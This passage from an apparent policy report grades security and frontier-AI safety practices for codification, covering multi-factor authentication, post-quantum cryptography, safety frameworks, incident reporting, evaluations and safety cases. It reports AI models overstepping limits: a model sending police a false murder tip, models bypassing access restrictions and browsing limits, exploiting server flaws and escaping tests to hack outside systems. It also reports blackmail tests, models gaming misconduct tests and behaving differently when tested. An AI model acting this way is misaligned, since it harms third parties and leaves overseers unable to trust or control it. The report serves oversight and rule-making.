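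The tests also check for different things, so a pass on one cannot make up for a fail on another. Mixed-character password rules had wide support, were at readiness level 9 and guarded against a familiar attack, so they would have passed on consensus, readiness and threat. Even with fails on the measure and the track record, they would have averaged 1.2 out of 2, higher than the average of 1 for a practice with five partials.

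The best argument against a minimum rule is that assessors make mistakes, and one wrong fail can block a mature practice. Suppose they wrongly fail a mature practice 5% of the time on each test, independently. A technical method must pass five tests, so they would reject a mature one about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). If a second, independent panel re-examined every fail and overturned those it disagreed with, wrongful rejections would fall to about 1%. But if each panel also misses 5% of real defects, a practice with one serious defect would get through about 10% of the time, up from 5% with a single panel.

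Whether a second panel is worth having depends on whether wrongly rejecting a practice would do more harm than wrongly accepting it. For a method that everyone must use for years, the committee should usually tolerate some wrongful rejections, because the sponsors can return with more evidence. A second panel makes more sense for a process rule that takes little effort to follow and is easy to withdraw. In both cases the committee handles errors openly, whereas averaging the results can hide a correctly identified defect.

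### Multi-factor authentication

One clause of the EU Code combines all three kinds of requirement. It sets a result by requiring providers to prevent unnecessary access to the parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models. It also names a method for enforcing this, multi-factor authentication, and lays down a process, a check at least every six months.

The scorecard for the method starts with an easier case, a rule that ordinary office staff must log in with two different kinds of authentication factor.

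| Test | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner consensus | Pass | TeleTrusT's experts and the Code's drafters both call for it, and the remaining disputes are mostly about which factors are best |
| Validated measure | Pass | An assessor can try to log in with a correct password alone, and firms can count the accounts that attackers take over |
| Stable threat | Pass | Attackers have found ways around some second factors, but firms can move to stronger ones |
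| Operational track record | Pass | Attackers test it constantly on a very large number of accounts |
| Technology readiness | Pass | Ordinary firms use it every day |

Multi-factor authentication has an impressive record. Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft estimated in 2023 that it reduced the risk of account takeover by about 99%, and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. People who turn it on may also be more careful in other ways, which would inflate the first figure. This matters less for the second, because care with a password helps little once an attacker has it. Microsoft sells the accounts it studied, but the effect is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

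A firm can still game the measure by requiring two-factor authentication for most staff but exempting senior managers, administrators or an old email system. The assessor should therefore choose which accounts to test and include the exempt ones.

The grades are lower for protecting the parameters of an unreleased model, which a determined group may target for months. Google reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. An attacker can set up a fake login page, collect the code and enter it on the real site within seconds. Hardware security keys resist this attack because they respond only to the website they were registered with.

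Against such attackers, text-message codes rate at most a partial on both threat and track record, so they are not ready to be the required method. The Code's clause does not specify which factors count, so a provider could comply with it by using text-message codes. The drafters could close that gap by requiring factors that withstand fake login pages.

### Post-quantum cryptography

Post-quantum algorithms are much newer. NIST called for proposals in December 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024, after three rounds of evaluation (cryptovision, 2025). One of the three, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key. The table shows grades for two possible rules, one requiring ML-KEM alone and the other requiring a hybrid of ML-KEM and a conventional algorithm.

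| Test | ML-KEM alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner consensus | Partial. NIST approves it, but European authorities want a hybrid | Partial. European authorities want it, but NIST does not require it |
| Validated measure | Partial. Assessors can check that software runs the algorithm correctly, but estimates of its strength depend on the best attack known so far | Partial, for the same reason |
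| Stable threat | Fail. A mathematical discovery could expose messages without warning | Partial. An attacker without a quantum computer has to break both algorithms |
| Operational track record | Fail. Nobody has attacked it with a large quantum computer | Partial. The conventional half has a long record against ordinary attackers |
| Technology readiness | Partial. Some large systems use it, but many firms have yet to install it | Partial. Web browsers use it widely, but other systems lag behind |

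Experts agree that users need to move to post-quantum cryptography, and an EU working group published a coordinated plan in June 2025, according to ANSSI's *A Coordinated Implementation Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025). Experts disagree, however, about how to make the move. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Developments in PQC* explains that European authorities want lattice-based algorithms such as ML-KEM used only in hybrids with classical algorithms, because cryptographers have studied them for less time. Signatures based on hash functions may be used alone. A committee should therefore not give "post-quantum cryptography" a single grade.

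The fail grade for ML-KEM's threat is harsh, and many cryptographers would probably give it a partial. One reason for caution is that SIKE, another candidate for agreeing on keys, had survived years of public scrutiny and reached NIST's fourth round before Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core. ML-KEM uses different mathematics that researchers have studied more thoroughly, but the December 2026 research on lattices reduced confidence in it somewhat. A partial would not change the verdict, because a technical method needs a pass.

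The missing track record is a different kind of problem, because years of running ML-KEM without a fault would show only that the software works. Like the Grover boiler's fusible plug, ML-KEM has never had to do the job it was installed for, so the upper bound on its failure rate in that job is 100%. Its first real trial will come when somebody has a large quantum computer, which will be too late to protect any messages an opponent has already stored.

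Post-quantum cryptography has quickly become more ready for use. In May 2025, experts at a meeting held by Fraunhofer AISEC thought the algorithms were available but much work remained to build them into systems and protocols. By the following year's meeting, Fraunhofer AISEC's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* reported the first real-world applications. UNINET used post-quantum cryptography in April 2025 as a constructed example of a measure that was not yet state of the art. It would have moved up and to the right on TeleTrusT's chart since then, as more experts recommended it and more firms installed it. The chart has no axis for the threat, and the evidence about the threat has become less reassuring.

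Neither version is mature enough to be a required technical method, but the committee also has to grade what firms use now. RSA alone has decades of use behind it and would pass easily on readiness, but it fails on threat because a large quantum computer would break it. The hybrid fails none of the tests and keeps a conventional algorithm in place, so it is safer than RSA alone even though it is less mature.

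## Frontier AI: frameworks, reporting and audits

Six organisational practices are the main candidates for codifying in frontier AI, though none of them directly stops a model from doing harm. A company publishes a safety framework and names the people responsible for severe risks. It documents each model, usually in a "model card" or "system card" that lists the tests, the results and the known limits. It reports incidents to the authorities and to anyone affected. It sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which it must add safeguards or stop. Finally, it pays outsiders to audit all of this.

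### What the frameworks have in common

Surveys in 2023 and 2024 found wide support for most of these practices, but companies' own documents are better evidence of what they have agreed to do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve cover safeguards for released models, accountability and future updates. Eleven cover the protection of a model's parameters from theft, an area in which companies can build on established security standards. Nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven describe how testers will draw out a model's full capabilities.

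*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, compared five of the frameworks with international risk standards, mainly ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. Both the frameworks and the standards make somebody senior responsible, provide for consulting outsiders and call for regular revision. The standards are stricter about responsibility. They require top management to answer for managing the risk, a separate body to oversee it, and the company to supply enough staff and money. Companies divide the work differently, with one officer at Anthropic deciding together with the chief executive, while OpenAI has an advisory group and a board committee. Most frameworks do not clearly address staffing and funding.

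The frameworks are ahead of the general standards on two other practices. The general standards do not explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents and rarely include testing by outsiders, whereas several frameworks include both. A company could therefore follow ISO 31000 fully and still omit two of the six practices.

### Thresholds and acceptable risk

The widest gap concerns how much risk is acceptable. Under the standards, a company decides how to measure likelihood and consequences, then sets its criteria in those terms. Aviation, for example, has a limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. The frameworks mostly describe capabilities instead, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with each capability needs. Ziosi and colleagues found little explanation of why companies set their thresholds where they did,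 or of how likely harm would be once a model crossed one. It is also unclear whether the same tier represents the same risk in biology as in automated AI research.

The extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* show that companies worried about the same danger also measure it against different baselines. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If three companies already sold models that help novices make a known pathogen, and a fourth released an equally helpful one, the new model would cross OpenAI's threshold but probably not Meta's.

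The definitions of severe harm differ just as widely. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, quote OpenAI's definition as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. No company gives the probability of such harm that it would accept. Without a probability, a limit on severity does very little to define acceptable risk. Killing 5,000 people is severe harm by OpenAI's definition whether the chance per year is one in 100 or one in a million, but the expected deaths are 50 a year in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

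Some thresholds also depend on what competitors do. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues read, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed themselves to judge a model's risk relative to what competitors were doing. One reason to allow this is that a company that holds back alone may reduce the overall danger very little. But if each company's limit depends on the others' limits, they can all become looser without any company breaking a rule.

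### Scoring the twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. They considered only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, gave more credit when a company said it "will" do something than when it said it "may", and weighted the four areas in the table equally.

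| Area | Median score | Score if one company adopted the best provision found anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Risk analysis, which includes thresholds, is the weakest area, since even combining the best provisions from all twelve companies would score only 28%. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk nobody has listed yet, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

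METR had found accountability in all twelve frameworks, yet the median score for governance was 20%. Both results are correct. Companies agree that a framework should cover accountability, and most describe how they decide whether to release a model. Few describe an independent person who can challenge that decision, and at least seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

Criteria from other industries may not suit AI, which could explain some of the low marks. Risk standards start from a product's intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single use. Aircraft engineers can also draw on decades of component failures, while AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Stelling and colleagues accept part of this and call their criteria an aspirational benchmark. The median of 18% is therefore a poor measure of how unsafe the companies are. The gap between 18% and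 51% is more informative, because AI companies wrote all the provisions behind the 51%. However, some of those companies build less capable models and may never have to act on their promises.

The scoring also has problems. Two reviewers checked the first scorers' marks but did not score the frameworks separately, so nobody knows how closely independent assessors would agree. SaferAI had also helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but another index, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. That index also covers what companies do, which can differ from what they write. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

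Companies also rewrite their frameworks. In August 2025 xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, but it published its reasons at length, so outsiders can at least judge them. When a company doesn't explain a change, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or found the old promise inconvenient.

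### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form and claimed to remember someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms.

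The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Press reports put that delay at two months.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out two days after that call. It describes three other kinds of unintended action. Claude models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. That may well be right, but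 outsiders cannot easily check it because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Another incident took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, was not found until August, while staff were gathering files for METR. Anthropic then ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

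This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of a search method. By the same calculation as for a relief valve with few trials, a method that finds all four could still miss up to 53% of such cases (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). That figure assumes the four are typical, but they all came from tests built by one outside partner.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a newer tool that blocks a model's action and alerts a person when the model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The tool would probably not have stopped the false tip, because Haiku was supposed to have internet access.

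A reporting rule should cover testing and internal use, since none of the models in these cases was working for a customer at the time. It should also cover some events that hurt nobody, since otherwise the tip would be excluded. The deadline is harder to write, because if it runs only from the day a company discovers an incident, a company that seldom looks could leave incidents unreported without missing it. The rule should therefore require companies to keep logs, search them at fixed intervals, and give the dates of the event, its discovery and the report. With those dates, the police could have seen how many of the 81 days Anthropic took to find the tip and how many it spent deciding what to do.

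Reports should also state how many runs the company searched, because ten incidents in a thousand runs call for a very different response from ten in a hundred million. The regulator needs a confidential version with the names, and the affected organisation needs to hear about the incident directly. An assessor could check whether a company can detect incidents by planting harmless fake ones in its logs and timing how long the company takes to report them.

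### What California and the EU already require

Legislators have begun to codify these practices before they are mature. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish frameworks and carry them out. The table compares SB 53, as passed, with the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice.

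| Practice | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it, follow it and update it every year | Write it, follow it and send it to the AI Office |
| Responsibility | Describe internal governance in the framework | Assign responsibilities at each level and provide resources |
| Documentation | Publish a report with each new frontier model | Send the AI Office a report on each model |
| Incidents | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days of learning of them, depending on the kind |
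| Thresholds | Describe how the company sets and assesses them | Define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| Outsiders | Describe how the company uses them to assess risks and safeguards | Have independent evaluators test models, with exceptions |

Both sets of deadlines start when the company finds out, so neither would have penalised a slow search for the false tip. SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly, counting loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is physically injured. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the law did not apply (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked the state to make the law stricter (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen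 SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's change of position after its own accident is fairly good evidence that the definition was too narrow.

SB 53 also makes vague promises safer for companies than clear ones. A company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. A company that promises to test every model each quarter takes a risk that it could avoid by saying only that it "may consider" further tests. The state could correct this by setting minimum contents for frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, led by Scott Singer, leaves open how detailed a framework should be. It generally favors letting companies design their practices while the government checks their claims. This makes sense where companies know most about the risks, as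 long as their claims are definite enough to check.

The Code requires measurable capability tiers, but eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying their capability thresholds. A company can comply by choosing a test score as the boundary. An assessor could then measure compliance exactly, even if nobody knew how the score relates to the risk.

### Borrowing processes from older industries

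Supporters of process rules point out that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk officers, incident reports and auditors for decades, so AI companies would only have to copy these practices. The scores partly support this view. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem in governance is adoption, because good provisions exist but most companies have not taken them up. Risk analysis may instead need methods that nobody has invented.

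A company can follow a process without becoming any safer. Lehman Brothers had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when it collapsed in 2008. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well with a threshold so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. The version of Anthropic's framework that they scored limits its outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

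Long use in other industries is good evidence that ordinary firms can carry out a process, and therefore that the process is ready. It is much weaker evidence that the process will reduce risk at an AI company. A bank's auditor can compare the loans in the books with what borrowers repay, but an AI company's auditor has no such figure to check the company's estimate of catastrophic risk against, and may be able to confirm only that somebody made an estimate.

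The processes are still worth requiring if rule-makers do not present them as proof of safety and if someone tests them as well as reading the paperwork. To test a framework, an assessor could give two outsiders the framework and the same invented test results, and ask each what the company would now do. If their answers differ, the framework is too vague to hold the company to. To test whether a risk officer has real authority, the assessor could look for releases the officer delayed and ask what happened next.

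### Grades for the six practices

Three of the practices do fairly well on the scorecard. The grades apply to modest versions, such as naming one responsible executive without prescribing the committees around them.

| Test | Publish a framework and follow it | Name a responsible executive | Document each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner consensus | Pass. Twelve companies publish one, and three states have passed laws on it | Pass. Risk standards and the leading frameworks agree that somebody senior must answer | Pass. Developers and lawmakers accept the duty, though they differ on detail |
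| Validated measure | Partial. Anyone can check that it exists, but vague promises are hard to enforce | Partial. An assessor can check the executive's powers but not their effect on safety | Partial. An assessor can compare the document with the test records |
| Stable threat | Partial. Yearly updates help, but companies hardly look for unlisted dangers | Pass. The duty covers new dangers as well as old ones | Partial. The document goes out of date when the model changes |
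| Operational track record | Partial. The first dates from 2023, and companies have since weakened some promises | Partial. The record is long in other industries and short in AI | Partial. Companies have done it for years, but unevenly |
| Technology readiness | Pass. Companies of very different sizes have managed it | Pass. Ordinary firms elsewhere do it routinely | Pass. Large developers do it for most releases |

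All three reach the grades that a process rule needs. Publishing and documenting are forms of record-keeping, so their value depends on whether outsiders can use what they get. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A rule on documentation could begin by requiring such a list. Separate oversight bodies and internal auditors are not ready for a detailed rule, because few AI companies have them and there is little guidance on how to fit them into companies as different as Anthropic and Google.

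The other three practices fall short.

| Test | Report incidents | Set risk thresholds | Commission outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner consensus | Partial. Most people want reports but disagree about what counts as an incident | Partial. Most companies use thresholds but disagree about baselines and figures | Partial. Support is wide, but auditors have no agreed criteria |
| Validated measure | Partial. An assessor can check dates and plant test cases, but nobody knows how many incidents companies miss | Fail. Assessors can't agree on "meaningful uplift", and nobody has linked the thresholds to a probability of harm | Fail. Auditors can check procedures but have no validated way to judge the remaining risk |
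| Stable threat | Partial. New kinds of incident keep appearing, but a broad definition can cover many of them | Fail. An unlisted danger would trigger nothing | Partial. An auditor may notice a new danger, but a model can change between audits |
| Operational track record | Partial. Companies have reported real incidents, one of them about seven months late | Partial. Companies have applied thresholds to real models, but cannot show that they were in the right place | Partial. There have been a few reviews, mostly of procedure |
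| Technology readiness | Partial. Any company can send a report, but finding the incidents is still difficult | Partial. Companies use rough thresholds, and few have measurable ones | Partial. A few companies commit to regular audits, and methods are still developing |

Incident reporting is the closest to being mature enough to codify, and a narrower reporting rule would already qualify. A company that knows its model has entered or altered someone else's system without permission should have to tell the owner and the regulator within days. Any company can do this, and it is hard to think of a good technical objection. The rule would also need to require companies to keep and search logs, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid reporting would be not to look for incidents.

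Thresholds are the furthest from being ready to codify. A rule can require companies to publish their thresholds, the baseline they measure from and their reasons for both, which is roughly what California has started to do. A rule that set the thresholds would have to choose between definitions of severe harm whose death counts differ by a factor of ten or more, and there is no evidence about which level of capability leads to harm on either scale.

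Audits of whether a company followed its procedures are closer to ready than audits of whether its model is safe. G42 has committed to yearly outside audits of whether it follows its framework, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept the logs and told the right people, but should refuse to certify that the company's model is safe to release.

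## Frontier AI: evaluations, safeguards and safety cases

An outside auditor could certify that a model is safe to release only if someone knew how to show that it is safe. Developers have several technical methods for this. They use capability evaluations to measure what a model can do, and occasionally run trials to find out whether it helps people do harm. They add safeguards against misuse, test how the model behaves when it has a chance to do wrong, and study its internal workings (interpretability). At least one company now combines the results in safety cases. Developers already base release decisions on some of these methods, although it is often unclear how much the results prove.

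### Capability evaluations

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks, such as answering virology exam questions or breaking into a simulated computer network, and count its successes. They try to draw out the model's best performance, since somebody with bad intentions would do the same. They then compare the result with a threshold.

Evaluation results can constrain a developer. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out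 how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier thought only that the model might reach that level, and further tests confirmed that it did. The finding obliged the company to add stronger safeguards. However, it also helped to advertise the model's power, and it does not prove that OpenAI would report every unwelcome result.

Benchmark scores are less reliable than they look. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' answers to questions that had been reworded without changing their meaning. On average, 15% to 30% of questions got at least two different answers. Rewording alone should not affect a good measure.

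Models can also answer a question correctly once and then fail when it is repeated or slightly changed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

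Much of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that errs at random on 3% of tries will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Kelly and colleagues also started from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the questions were harder for models than ordinary easy ones. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved understanding a picture.

These results show how much a score depends on the counting rule, although they don't concern dangerous abilities. Kelly and colleagues chart both extremes for 12 of the models. If one success in several tries is enough, all 12 score at least 98.5%. If a model has to succeed every time, the weakest scores 18.6%. Both figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. A test for dangerous abilities should count any success, because an attacker needs only one working design, while a test of a safeguard should count any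 failure, because the safeguard has to work every time. If a rule required companies to report a model's "accuracy" without saying how to count it, each company could choose the figure it preferred.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A regulator also needs to know whether test scores are related to harm. Leading models outperform experts on some written biology tests, so developers worry that these models could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Researchers can test this more directly with a controlled trial, in which they give AI to one group of people, withhold it from another and compare what the two groups achieve.

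*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

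Hong and colleagues registered in advance that success meant completing the three central tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes, so its data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a 90% chance would take about 440 people in each group.

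There were also signs that AI helped somewhat. At growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

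The trial is still strong evidence against treating a test score as a forecast. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%. They overestimated both figures and, very probably, the effect. Participants faced difficulties that a written test would not measure. Expert-level answers are less useful to somebody who cannot tell when they are wrong, and the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because much laboratory work is easier to learn by watching.

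The result covers only one set of models, used by beginners in the summer of 2025, and does not show that current models are harmless. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, because models are improving and people are getting better at using them. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and the materials, which made the work easier than it would be in reality.

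### Tests of a model's own conduct

A model can also cause harm without a malicious user. To test for this, developers put it in an invented situation where wrongdoing would help it reach a goal. For example, they might have it play a company's email assistant, let it discover that an engineer plans to shut it down, and see whether it tries blackmail.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in tests that tempted them to do so. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training this behaviour out of them. On three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

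Anybody who saw only those scores would think the problem nearly solved. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases before release, almost never attempted blackmail in the test. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than later models did. (The only other released model with this training was Haiku 4.5, which later sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Nobody has shown a connection.)

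Kutasov and colleagues also found a better method, which was to train the model to advise users about the users' own ethical dilemmas, a task quite different from the test. This produced the same improvement in the test score with about a twenty-eighth of the training text, and the resulting model also did best overall in the separate audit. Both methods therefore raised the score, but only this one improved the model more broadly, and that difference could not be seen from the score alone. This is an unusually clean experimental example of Goodhart's law. Anthropic was studying its own models, but the result is more believable because it reflects badly on a method Anthropic had used itself.

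Other findings cast further doubt on these tests. The misconduct rate rose when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though the name should make no difference. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. Reading a model's visible reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check.

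If a regulator required a misconduct rate below 1% on a published test, companies could meet the requirement by training on similar cases. It would be better for an outside body to keep a second set of cases that no developer sees, and to compare each model's results on the two sets.

### Interpretability

Looking inside a language model might avoid the problem of relying on its behaviour. Each request produces a pattern of activity in the model. Researchers look for patterns that correspond to ideas such as deception, then strengthen or suppress them to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

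Interpretability needs to be tested on planted defects, just as inspectors who look for cracks are. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This is encouraging, but the test used only one planted defect, and the successful teams could also search the model's training data, so it is hard to say how much interpretability contributed. It is harder still to say how often interpretability would miss a defect that arose by accident in a much larger model.

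### Safeguards against misuse

Safeguards are the technical method users are most likely to notice. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that check requests and answers, watch for suspicious accounts, and limit who can use the most capable versions. Several safeguards are better than one if they do not all fail on the same requests.

An assessor can send a safeguarded model a set of known harmful requests and count how many it answers. The assessor should also send legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first test. Comparisons between companies are much weaker evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Chouldechova and others showing that differences in attack success rates often come from how the researchers measured success. A small failure rate can still mean many failures. If one harmful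 request in 10,000 gets through, a million harmful requests will produce a hundred failures. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently" minimise the risk but does not specify how many failures would be acceptable.

Nobody can yet work out how much harm a given blocking rate prevents. The trial by Hong and colleagues could in principle have measured the safeguards' effect on people directly by including a third group that used models with their classifiers on. But so few people succeeded even with the classifiers off that a third group of the same size would have shown almost nothing about that effect.

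Cost is also an issue for rule-makers. OpenAI's new monitoring of Astra has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Smaller developers may find that hard to afford. A company that publishes its model's parameters cannot monitor its users, so a monitoring rule can only cover models that companies run on their own servers.

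### Four models in seven weeks

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, four or five new models would come out during an eight-week trial. Similarly, participants in a study by Hong and colleagues got access to GPT-5 fifteen days before the study ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The results appeared six months later.

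Each release also starts a new operating record. Suppose reviewers check 500 long transcripts a day for serious misconduct and find none. After 12 days, roughly the average gap between Google's releases, they have 6,000 clean transcripts, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of one serious incident in 2,000. If a newer model then replaces the old one, they have to start again. An automated search of millions of transcripts would make the bound far lower, but reviewers would have to measure how many incidents the search misses.

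Older models stay in use, so their records keep growing. Haiku 4.5, for example, was about nine months old when it sent the false tip. But regulators worry most about the newest and most capable models, which always have the shortest records. So far there is no agreed way to show that a new model is similar enough to the last one for part of the earlier record to apply to it.

The companies' own rules do not last long either. Constantin reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it had published 16 months earlier, in April 2025. Even a quick international committee needs 18 months to draft a standard, so one that began with the framework when it was published would still have been drafting. Two weeks after that report, OpenAI applied the old framework's Critical threshold to Astra.

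### Safety cases for AI

A safety case sets out a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, the evidence for the claim, and the argument that connects the two. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Industries from car-making to healthcare have since adopted them, and they are now required for high-rise buildings.

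Long use has not made safety cases reliable. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that a recent safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and fear that AI developers could repeat it.

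OpenAI has moved quickly towards safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and from staff use to release.

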